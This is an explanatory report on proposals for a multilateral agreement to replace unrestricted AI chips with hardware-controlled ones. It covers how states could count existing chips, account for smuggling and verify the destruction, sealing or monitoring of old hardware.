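# Replacing unrestricted AI chips under a multilateral agreement, and verifying that only controlled compute remains

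## What would it mean to replace unrestricted AI chips with controlled ones?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The chips in use today are unrestricted, meaning that whoever holds one can run any program on it, and no hardware mechanism requires them to disclose what they ran. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree to move to controlled chips, which would have a mechanism that proves or enforces compliance with shared rules. Such an agreement would be a form of arms control, covering computing capacity as earlier treaties covered missiles or plutonium. As with other arms control, the difficulty is that a party giving up its old chips needs to know that its rivals have done the same.

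Five works set out the main proposals. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of nuclear inspections and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worked out what institutions one design of controlled chip would need, from a chip registry to factory oversight. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent ways of checking compliance, ranging from security features inside the chips to power meters, whistleblowers and spies. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined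 which kinds of AI agreement states could verify under pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training above a set amount of computation and keep all but small groups of chips in monitored facilities. Aarne and Scher also coauthored the Harack report, and Miles Brundage coauthored two of the five works, so agreement among them should not be counted as five independent opinions.

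As of late November 2026, no such agreement exists, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not exist either. In September, after weeks of calls from technology and political figures for stricter regulation, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to government texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which also notes that Donald Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the meeting to keep humans involved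 in military decisions that use AI, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these announcements provides for counting chips or admitting inspectors.

### Why chips, and why so many

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An accelerator, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), does this faster than an ordinary processor because it performs many of these operations at once. People often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. Two chips that are each half as fast as an H100 make one H100-equivalent.

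A little arithmetic shows why one chip, or a dozen, will not do. If a training run takes C operations in total, and N chips each have a top speed of r operations a second and spend a fraction u of that speed on useful work, the run lasts

T = C / (N × r × u).

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was not especially large for its time. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 4 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At half that rate, a single chip would need about 250 years to train the model, and two thousand chips working together without further loss would need about 46 days. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen H100s, so two thousand would cost about $60 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

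Chips appeal to people who want to write a treaty because they are physical assets, which Harack and colleagues argue makes it easier to place verifiable controls on compute. Anyone can copy the other two ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, onto a drive. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) add in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the supply chain has very few firms, so new chips can come from only a few places. One weakness of the argument is that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold reduction each year and conclude that research itself would need restricting. Aarne and Petrie are less worried. They argue that the same improvements usually help whoever has the most chips, so the most capable models should still come from large clusters, and an agreement can follow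 the frontier as it moves. Both positions assume that large quantities of chips matter at the frontier now, but they differ on how long a fixed limit on computation would stay useful.

### What a controlled chip could do

A controlled chip could report on its own use. It would issue an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of what the device is and what it is running, and a foreign inspector could check the signature without seeing the model or the data. The chip could also limit what its owner does, for instance by capping the computation in one training run or the number of other chips it will work with. Or it could block all use, for example if its operating licence has lapsed or if it cannot confirm that it is near a trusted landmark.

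Weak versions of the reporting function are already on the market. Confidential computing, a set of security features that encrypt data while a processor works on it, includes one such version, called attestation. But its makers built it for commercial customers, and Aarne and Petrie observe that commercial designs usually assume a much weaker attacker than a government with physical possession of the chip. Owners can also refuse to cooperate, most simply, as Scher and colleagues note, by never installing the new firmware on an existing chip.

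*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for ARIA, a British public research funder, proposes a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A tamper-detecting enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world would go through the guarantee processor, which would have access to them and could sign statements about them. The guarantee processors on many chips could combine their statements into one claim, such as that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, without disclosing the actual number. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate mechanism would wipe the secret key with which the device signs its claims. It might also blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip,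 permanently disabling it. The whole design would be open source so that each state could examine it for itself.

States could use such a device for verification only, or for automatic enforcement as well. Under verification only, the owner can run anything. Other parties can ask for proof of what the owner ran, but an owner who refuses faces consequences only if governments respond by stopping further chip sales or imposing sanctions. Under automatic enforcement, the guarantee processor's firmware contains a ruleset, and the device will not carry out a computation that breaks it. Changing the rules would take the signatures of several key states or of a large majority, and a device that missed its regular update (every three months, in the example Petrie and colleagues use) would stop working. Automatic enforcement can therefore stop a terrorist group that does not care about sanctions,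 whereas verification alone cannot. But a state has to accept machines in its own data centres whose rules it cannot change alone. Aarne and Petrie also distinguish a ruleset that binds all users alike from discretionary enforcement, where some party can restrict or shut down a particular owner's chips. A rival would probably find discretionary enforcement more alarming.

Even a perfect device of this kind could not detect the purpose of a computation. A search for weaknesses in a computer network looks the same on the chip whether the user means to repair them or to break in. So the rules have to concern what the device can observe, such as the computation's size, the training method or the score on a test.

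The device is also not ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but expect a high standard of physical security to take several years of work. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies in their own scheme have yet to be built or stress-tested. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They favour making that effort, and their estimate is not based on a pilot project. Still, all three groups agree that the remaining problems are engineering problems.

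### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose the engineering succeeds. The parties to an agreement would still want assurance about something much larger than any one chip, namely that only controlled compute remains accessible. That sounds like a single claim. It contains at least five:

1. The parties counted the old stock in full.
2. They destroyed every chip in it, retrofitted it with controls, or put it under guard.
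3. The replacement chips carry controls that work.
4. The controls go on working after installation, in buildings that the owner runs.
5. Nobody is hiding unrestricted chips or making new ones.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. A government might shred every chip on its list in front of foreign cameras, but the list might omit a fifth of its chips. A replacement chip might leave the factory with working controls and have them secretly removed a year later. Aarne and Petrie accept that, at least at first, nobody could treat the enclosure as perfectly tamper-proof, so they want random inspections. Even a complete count of chips would soon be out of date if a factory resumed making unrestricted ones. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to produce its own chips could gradually leave even an automatically enforced agreement this way, without anyone's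 permission.

"Replacement" overstates what would happen to the existing chips. Scher and colleagues would keep them under monitoring to preserve the safe use of current AI models. They acknowledge that a state that decided to break the agreement would already have the hardware, whereas rebuilding might take it a decade or more if the parties had decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain. Aarne and Petrie hope to recall and retrofit "some fraction" of the old chips after a census. Under either plan, many unrestricted chips would remain for years, and the agreement would depend on guards and cameras as much as on new chips.

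The parties need all five claims to be true, so their confidence in the whole can't be higher than their confidence in the weakest claim, and it will usually be lower. If each claim were 95% certain and the doubts were independent, the chance that all five held would be 0.95^5, or about 77%. This figure is only an illustration, because real doubts would not be independent. A government set on cheating might well try several methods together. But because doubts about the other four claims would remain, a very good answer to one of the five questions (a superb tamper-proof casing, for example) raises overall confidence less than one might hope.

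The claims can also be false by a little or a lot. A missing crate of fifty chips or a missing data centre of fifty thousand would make the census false, but only the data centre could be used to train a large model in secret. Scher and colleagues insist that the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what counts. Even if new controlled chips outnumber the old stock many times over, the old chips can do exactly as much as before, though they make up a smaller share of the world's computing power.

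The word "accessible" matters because a state can use chips that it neither owns nor hosts. Companies routinely rent computing power over the internet, so a state with no unrestricted chips on its territory may still be able to use many abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Counting chips by location would therefore not be enough for a multilateral agreement.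 Inspectors would also need to know who can log in to them, and the states that host large data centres would have to join the agreement or have some arrangement with it.

### Correct is not the same as complete

Nuclear inspectors have long distinguished between correct and complete declarations, and the distinction fits these claims well. A state that joins a non-proliferation agreement declares how much nuclear material it has and where. The declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing from it. According to Baker, inspectors check correctness by measuring the material at declared sites, verifying each facility's layout and keeping it under surveillance. To check completeness, they have to look for undeclared sites without a list. They rely on tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information, and investigate once they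 have a suspect location. Checking completeness is much harder, and an early inspection system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

With AI chips, most of what inspectors could do inside a building they have permission to enter would check correctness. They could watch the destruction of listed chips, test the controls on the replacements, and return later to see whether the seals were intact. Checking completeness would mean looking for hidden warehouses and unregistered production lines. The opening census needs both checks, because comparing the serial numbers on a list with the chips in the racks would not reveal chips that were never listed.

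Baker and colleagues make the same distinction between declared and undeclared uses of computing power, and they divide undeclared use into two kinds. The first could take place in a hidden data centre or across a large, scattered collection of chips. The second could take place in a known data centre while its operator claims that the machines are idle or busy with something else. To detect the second kind, inspectors would need an account of what the chips had been doing as well as a full list of buildings.

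Better controls help far more with verifying that a declaration is correct than with verifying that it is complete. A guarantee processor can attest to what its own chip has done, and many of them together can account for an entire data centre, but none can attest to a chip that has no guarantee processor. An unrestricted chip hidden in a basement sends no signed statement, so inspectors can't use signed statements to tell that basement from an empty one. Searches that find nothing can't prove a declaration complete either, though a single undeclared chip would prove it incomplete. Aarne and Petrie think a census could reach very high coverage, since a fairly small number of companies hold most of the relevant chips in a limited number of large data centres. They doubt that anyone could prove conclusively that no secret government facility exists, partly because a government can pressure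 companies under its jurisdiction to falsify their records.

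## Which chips would be covered, and how would the existing stock be counted?

Governments need to agree on which processors count as AI chips before they can count the existing stock. Otherwise, two governments reporting honestly could submit lists that differ by hundreds of thousands of chips. Aarne and Petrie want the treaty body to define an AI-relevant chip, a cluster big enough for extra oversight, and a data centre. They suggest no figures, because the right ones depend on the agreement's goals and the technology of the time. They think writing these definitions is feasible, and their main evidence is that the United States has already done something similar.

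### Where to draw the line

The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Entry 3A090 on its control list defines these chips by technical characteristics rather than by brand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) mentions one metric for such a rule, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000 based on its 16-bit speed. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the score is the same, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed in another format.

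Aarne and Petrie judge that the October 2023 version of 3A090 successfully covered the relevant chips. They observe that legal ways around the rule gave way to widespread smuggling, and people seldom smuggle what they can buy legally. This judgment is a little generous, because Nvidia developed a chip that complied with the controls, the H20, and introduced it in 2024. China had legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents, by the time Washington imposed a further licensing requirement on the chip in April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

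A treaty would have the same problem. Wherever it sets the performance threshold, manufacturers will have a reason to build chips just under it, and buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Older data-centre chips may also fall below the threshold, even though they weren't designed to avoid it. Epoch AI counts 400 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, as 126 H100-equivalents, or a little under a third of an H100 each. A threshold of half an H100 would therefore exempt the A100. But 10,000 A100s add up to about 3,150 H100-equivalents, which on paper is more than the 2,000 H100s that could train DeepSeek-R1 in 46 days.

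One solution is to set two thresholds. Aarne and Petrie would set the registration threshold comparatively low, since a registry is cheap to run and the parties could extend more oversight to the weaker chips later if they turned out to be dangerous. Stricter duties would start at a higher threshold and could depend on how many chips are kept in one place. In the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, for example, monitoring begins at the equivalent of sixteen H100s. Aarne and Petrie also expect the parties to renegotiate the thresholds continually, because no mechanism could stop a state with its own chip industry from ignoring a new threshold.

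A low threshold would make the existing stock harder to count, though, because records get worse as chips get older and more varied. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022. Epoch AI infers from their low power draw that they were a mixture of several models, and leaves them out of its estimates because the mix is unclear and many have probably gone out of service. A treaty body with a low threshold would have to find out what happened to them. It would also have to count chips that companies make for their own use. Meta and Microsoft both have such chips, which Epoch AI omits from its comparison of ownership because the numbers are small. A performance-based definition would cover them, but there are no sales records to check, so inspectors would have to get the numbers from the factories.

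### The exemption for gaming cards

Consumer graphics cards are harder to deal with. Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker at AI work than its best data-centre chips, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, and are arguably better value. A rule based on performance alone could therefore cover cards in private homes all over the world, where inspectors won't count them.

Aarne and Petrie think the agreement could exempt gaming cards, provided that states make reasonable efforts to keep anyone from stockpiling them. A government or large company that filled a data centre with these cards would have to hide it from both inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. The parties could also ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Aarne and Petrie doubt that enough cards exist for such a stockpile, and a buyer who took a large share of them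 would be conspicuous. They also don't expect anyone to train a very powerful model, by the standards of the day, across a great many home computers. Small users with bad intentions could run or adjust a model on a few cards, but they probably wouldn't have the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful models. Restricting new cards would do little to stop these users, because it would be impractical to recall the cards already sold.

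Several developments could defeat this argument, most directly progress in training over slow connections. Koopmanschap and Barten, who leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis, warn that low-bandwidth training would let the same computation run on consumer GPUs and scattered hardware. Aarne and Petrie are confident about the extreme case of home computers but concede significant uncertainty about training across several data centres. A state might try something in between, such as fifty ordinary warehouses with a few thousand gaming cards in each. Inspectors would not easily find these sites, and the state could manage them far more easily than computers in a million homes.

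The claim that small users are harmless also depends on powerful models staying secure, because a few cards become much more useful once somebody steals, leaks or publishes the weights. If compute requirements fall threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a job that takes 2,000 H100s now would take about 25 in four years (2,000 / 3^4), and a small firm could match that with gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie's point that the largest clusters stay ahead is a fair reply if the agreement is meant to govern the frontier, but it is much weaker if the aim is to keep some fixed dangerous ability out of everyone's hands.

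As a precaution, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on general-purpose capability or fast networking, so that most consumer chips would resemble those in game consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software. They also argue that a census could probably reduce the unaccounted-for compute to an amount comparable with marginal sources such as consumer chips. If exempting consumer chips is safe, there's little point in counting data-centre chips more precisely than that, since a cheat could use gaming cards instead.

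### Taking the census

Nuclear arms control offers a model for counting existing chips. Under the stronger treaties between Washington and Moscow, Baker writes, each state reported the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons, and the other checked the reports with satellites and on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurement. A chip census would also start with reports and then check them, but it would cover millions of chips, most of them owned by companies.

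Aarne and Petrie would base the census on chip makers' records and any existing government registries. A maker knows which models it shipped, how many, when and to whom. But the first buyer is often a firm that assembles servers, so the maker's invoice may not name the company that ends up with the chip. Some chips will also be in warehouses or on ships on the day of the count. Nvidia alone held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

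Next, owners would declare what they hold. Inspectors could test a declaration before visiting any site by comparing the number of chips with the power capacity. CoreWeave, for example, reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. That is an increase of 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts for each added GPU. Epoch AI separately calculated from Nvidia's server specifications that an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment should draw about 1,454 watts, which is within about 1% of CoreWeave's figure. If CoreWeave had reported half as many new GPUs with the same added power, the result would have been nearly 3,000 watts each, which would have raised questions. An owner who understated both chips and power in proportion would pass this test, so inspectors would also want the electricity company's figures.

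The third source is a register of data centres, which ties each declared chip to a building. This can be difficult because the chip's owner, the building's operator and the user may be three different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the compute they use. Cloud companies own most of the rest. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors visit registered data centres at random to look for undeclared clusters.

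Then somebody has to look at the chips. Inspectors need not read every serial number to find out whether a list is broadly honest. If a fraction f of the entries on it are false, and the inspectors check n entries chosen at random, the chance that they find no false entry is

(1 − f)^n.

If 1% of entries are false, 300 random checks have about a 5% chance of missing all of them. That chance is nearly the same for a list of three million chips as for one of thirty thousand. But this calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a false entry. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives quotes a December 2024 investigation by the news outlet The Information, which found that smugglers, told of a coming inspection, had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Because a label on a server is therefore poor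 evidence, inspectors would need to check an identity inside the chip itself where one exists. They would also need to seal sites or count them at the same time, so that nobody could move machines between sites and have them counted twice.

In the last step, reconciliation, the treaty body compares all these records and asks about every difference. Documents produced for another purpose are especially useful here. Baker recounts that Syria told nuclear inspectors that some material was for shielded radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. In the chip trade, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000, over a third of the total, may have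 gone to China, but this remains an allegation.

Customs records can expose a gap in the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calls this consistent with smuggling. Trade statistics can't establish much more than that, so someone still has to find out which country's records are wrong.

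### What the public record shows

Nobody has carried out such a census, but Epoch AI has attempted the parts that an outsider can do. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China collectively, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Its survey of large data centres located only about 15% of the total, or some three million chips.

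These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips, but Epoch AI normally reports totals in H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure is also close to the 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 that chipbriefing, in *Weekly*, quotes from press coverage of Epoch AI's data. The two measures can differ widely because newer chips are faster. By Epoch AI's estimate, CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, or 852,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would count physical chips, so a census would have to record the number of each model and then convert to H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it uses peak arithmetic speed and ignores differences in memory and networking.

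Epoch AI traces chips to their owners by estimation, without seeing lists of the owners' chips. For Nvidia chips, it starts from Nvidia's revenue and the company's statements that its largest customers account for around half of data-centre sales. It divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares until they fit what the companies report about their spending. It assigns ownership of the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to the designer. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs to get a range. This is a sensible way to estimate how much each company has, but it can't establish where any particular chip is.

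A treaty body would start in a much better position because it would have legal access to invoices and buildings. The survey that found 15% looked only for large facilities, so the figure is a weak guide to how well a determined census would do. Concentrated ownership would also help. According to Epoch AI, the five companies above held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so accurate declarations from those five would cover most of the stock. The stock is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself.

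The gaps are largest for China, whose stock a rival would most want to know. Federal Reserve (2026) staff used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and information about China's computing infrastructure was opaque. The 20.2 million total is also out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google, which Epoch AI counts as two million H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of that total.

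### Chips that the records put in the wrong country

Smuggling estimates are the best available evidence of how inaccurate honest-looking records can be. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 466,000 chips, and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

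Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it compiled indictments and press investigations involving about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, reduced the total to account for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each (between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year), then added an allowance for buyers who avoid the market. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000.

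The weakest input is the detection rate. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, and says that evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced its choice. For every 100,000 chips detected, that range implies between 125,000 and a million smuggled. The rough agreement between studies adds little confidence, because Epoch AI modelled its second method on the CNAS one, and a third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the CNAS figure.

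Still, if the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but about a third of China's. The makers' totals would still be accurate, because Nvidia made and sold these chips. But its accounts list them as sales to server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, which no longer have them. A census based on these records could therefore be almost right about the world total while missing about a third of the compute in China, the country whose rivals care most about the count.

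The smugglers evaded American export law, but selling the chips inside China is legal, so a Chinese government that joined an agreement could order the current owners to declare them. Owners would hesitate if declaring the chips exposed their suppliers to prosecution in the United States. The parties might therefore need an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a fixed date. It would be odd for Washington to grant one, but perhaps better than leaving several hundred thousand chips uncounted.

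### Balancing the books

Once there is an opening count, the parties can keep it up to date with a simple identity, applied to each country and each model of chip:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − eliminated − failed.

Suppose a country declares 2,000,000 chips at the start of a year. During the year it makes 300,000, imports 500,000, exports 100,000, destroys 400,000 under the agreement and reports 40,000 failures. It should end the year with 2,260,000. If inspectors find only 2,235,000, then 25,000 chips are unaccounted for, and the country has to explain the difference. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel, which gives a second check. If one country's recorded exports to another don't match the other's recorded imports, as with Malaysia and China, the national ledgers won't add up to the world ledger.

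Suppose the same country had hidden 100,000 chips before the census, so that its true opening stock was 2,100,000 and its true closing stock is 2,360,000. Inspectors visit only declared sites, where they count 2,260,000, as the ledger predicts. The books balance every year because the hidden chips are missing from both sides of the equation. The identity is good at catching chips that leave the system after the opening count, but finding chips that never entered it requires a separate search.

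The "failed" term is nearly as troublesome. An owner could report 40,000 failures when only 20,000 chips had failed and keep the other 20,000 in a warehouse, and the totals would again match. Aarne and Petrie would send failed controlled chips to a trusted facility for destruction. The same rule could apply to old chips, so that no chip is removed from the count until its remains have been handed over.

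That works from the start of the agreement onwards, but it does not help with chips that owners scrapped earlier. A treaty body could try to reconstruct the opening stock by adding up all the chips that makers had ever shipped and subtracting those that had failed, which is feasible because the industry is so young. But if owners claimed that they had already scrapped 5% of 20.2 million chips, inspectors would have to accept the claim for about a million chips without proof or track down old disposal records.

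Even a 1% error in a count of 20.2 million would be 202,000 chips. If these are H100-equivalents, that is slightly more than the largest AI data centre in the world had in February 2025, when Epoch AI put Colossus 1, in Memphis, at 200,000. It is less than a third of the roughly 700,000 at the largest known site in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At half their top speed, and without further losses, 202,000 H100s could do that in 57 days.

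An error of 1% would be a good result. Epoch AI's 90% interval for CoreWeave, which publishes more about its chips than most owners, still extends about 3% either side of the central estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, or grew about 2% a week, so if some owners counted a week later than others, the totals could differ by more than 1% even if everyone reported honestly. The parties would need to set a single date for the count and track every chip that left a factory after it.

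Whether a 1% error is dangerous depends on how it is distributed. Ten thousand owners who each undercount by twenty chips would leave the same gap in the world total as one government hiding 200,000 chips in a secret data centre, but the two cases might look different in individual owners' accounts. Careless errors should fall in both directions and appear across many owners and models, whereas a deliberate diversion should leave a shortfall in the newest chips, concentrated among a few buyers. A government that knew this would spread its purchases over many front companies, but this would involve more people who might talk.

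## What would happen to the old chips, and in what order?

A chip remains unrestricted after it is listed in the census. The parties can destroy it, seal it away without power, let it keep running under surveillance, or retrofit it with a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. They would probably do some of each, because a cloud company's newest chips and a university's ageing ones need different treatment.

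| Treatment | What inspectors must see | Cost to the owner | How a state could reverse it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The listed chip going in and its remains coming out | The chip's full value | Only by making or buying new chips | Needs agreed procedures, but no new technology |
| Sealed storage | Unbroken seals and no power | All use of the chip, plus storage | By breaking the seals and reinstalling the chips | Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras |
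| Monitored operation | The chips, and enough of their activity to rule out banned training | Inspections and perhaps slower networks | By expelling the inspectors | Counting could start now, but checks on use need development |
| Retrofit | The fitting of the enclosure, and later checks for tampering | The device, lost time and some performance | By defeating the enclosure | Years of development |

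### Destroying them

Nobody can put a shredded processor back into service, so destruction gives rivals the firmest assurance. But inspectors have to be sure that the processor in the shredder is the one on the list. Under a hypothetical agreement that Baker describes, data-centre AI chips could be only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Elimination facilities would destroy chips that nobody will use again, for instance to recover their metals. An owner could cheat by reporting that it had melted chips that it had kept. Baker proposes elimination inspections, in which inspectors watch staff carry out a prescribed procedure, with unattended surveillance equipment as a second check.

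An owner might also cheat before the chips are melted, by sending dead or cheaper chips under the serial numbers of good ones, or by removing valuable parts and handing over the rest. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed beside the processor, would be an obvious target, because AI chips depend on it and two or three companies make most of it. Inspectors would therefore want to confirm each chip's identity on arrival, watch the chip until it is destroyed, and examine the remains.

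Scher and colleagues deal with some of these problems by putting the burden of proof on the owner. In their draft treaty, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the inspections, certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips unsupervised or salvage parts without permission. The draft leaves the details of destruction to a future annex.

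The owner loses the chip's whole value, about $31,000 for an H100 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

Baker also suggests an alternative that depends less on watching the chips being melted. Owners would store old chips for a set period, until they were unusable or obsolete, before destroying them, so faking the destruction would gain little. But a commercially obsolete chip still runs as fast as ever. If the compute needed for a given AI ability kept falling threefold each year, a chip stored for three years could then do 27 times as much towards that ability as when it went in. Storage therefore suits only an agreement whose limits move with the frontier of AI development.

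### Switching them off

Stored chips need not eventually be destroyed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch chips off whenever the technical body can't get enough assurance about what they are doing. Inspectors or approved devices then check continually that the chips stay off. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying that they are used only as permitted, because a chip without power can't train anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, already uses the necessary equipment, including more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues.

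AI chips typically have a life of only a few years, so sealing them for three years might cost the owner nearly as much as destroying them. Sealing preserves more for the owner's government, which could break the seals and use the chips again. In December 2002, North Korea removed IAEA seals and cameras from its plutonium facilities, where about 8,000 spent fuel rods had been in monitored storage since the 1990s, and expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew at once, but that didn't stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. A state with several hundred thousand sealed chips could unseal them and finish a large training run in far less time.

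### Keeping them running under guard

Most owners would rather keep their chips running, and Scher and colleagues would let them if inspectors can supervise the chips' use. Article V of their draft, on chip consolidation, covers every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would have to find these clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. For example, inspectors might have to be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state's chips were spread over too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order it to consolidate them further.

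Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre would stay where it is, with monitoring added. Smaller clusters might have to move to a bigger site, and their owners would then use them over the internet, as cloud customers do already. Groups of chips below the limit could stay outside the monitoring system, provided that nobody linked them together or rotated them among sites to avoid it. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly because 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, and they would ban any training run larger than that.

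The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect states to locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but they acknowledge that moving the smaller clusters may require new data-centre capacity, which usually takes longer than four months to build. They also describe a staged version in which data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Staging would make the work easier for inspectors to manage, but it would also give states more time to hide chips.

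Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to make sure that nobody uses them to train a forbidden model. One fairly simple approach is to change the network rather than the chips, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions with a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the traffic of a large training run spread over many such groups. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to any code. They would also have to keep checking the network, because an owner could undo the change with faster cables.

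Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme that could make replacement unnecessary for many purposes. They would add monitoring hardware to the networks of existing data centres. As data passes through, this hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it. To let another state check a computation, the owner supplies the code and data to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. If the material matches the earlier commitments, the owner has not substituted anything. The neutral data centre then runs the other state's tests on it and releases only the results. Inspectors have to examine and continuously monitor the original site so that no traffic bypasses the new hardware. In a second version, the commitments come from confidential-computing features already present on some leading AI chips.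 A data centre could use both versions as independent checks.

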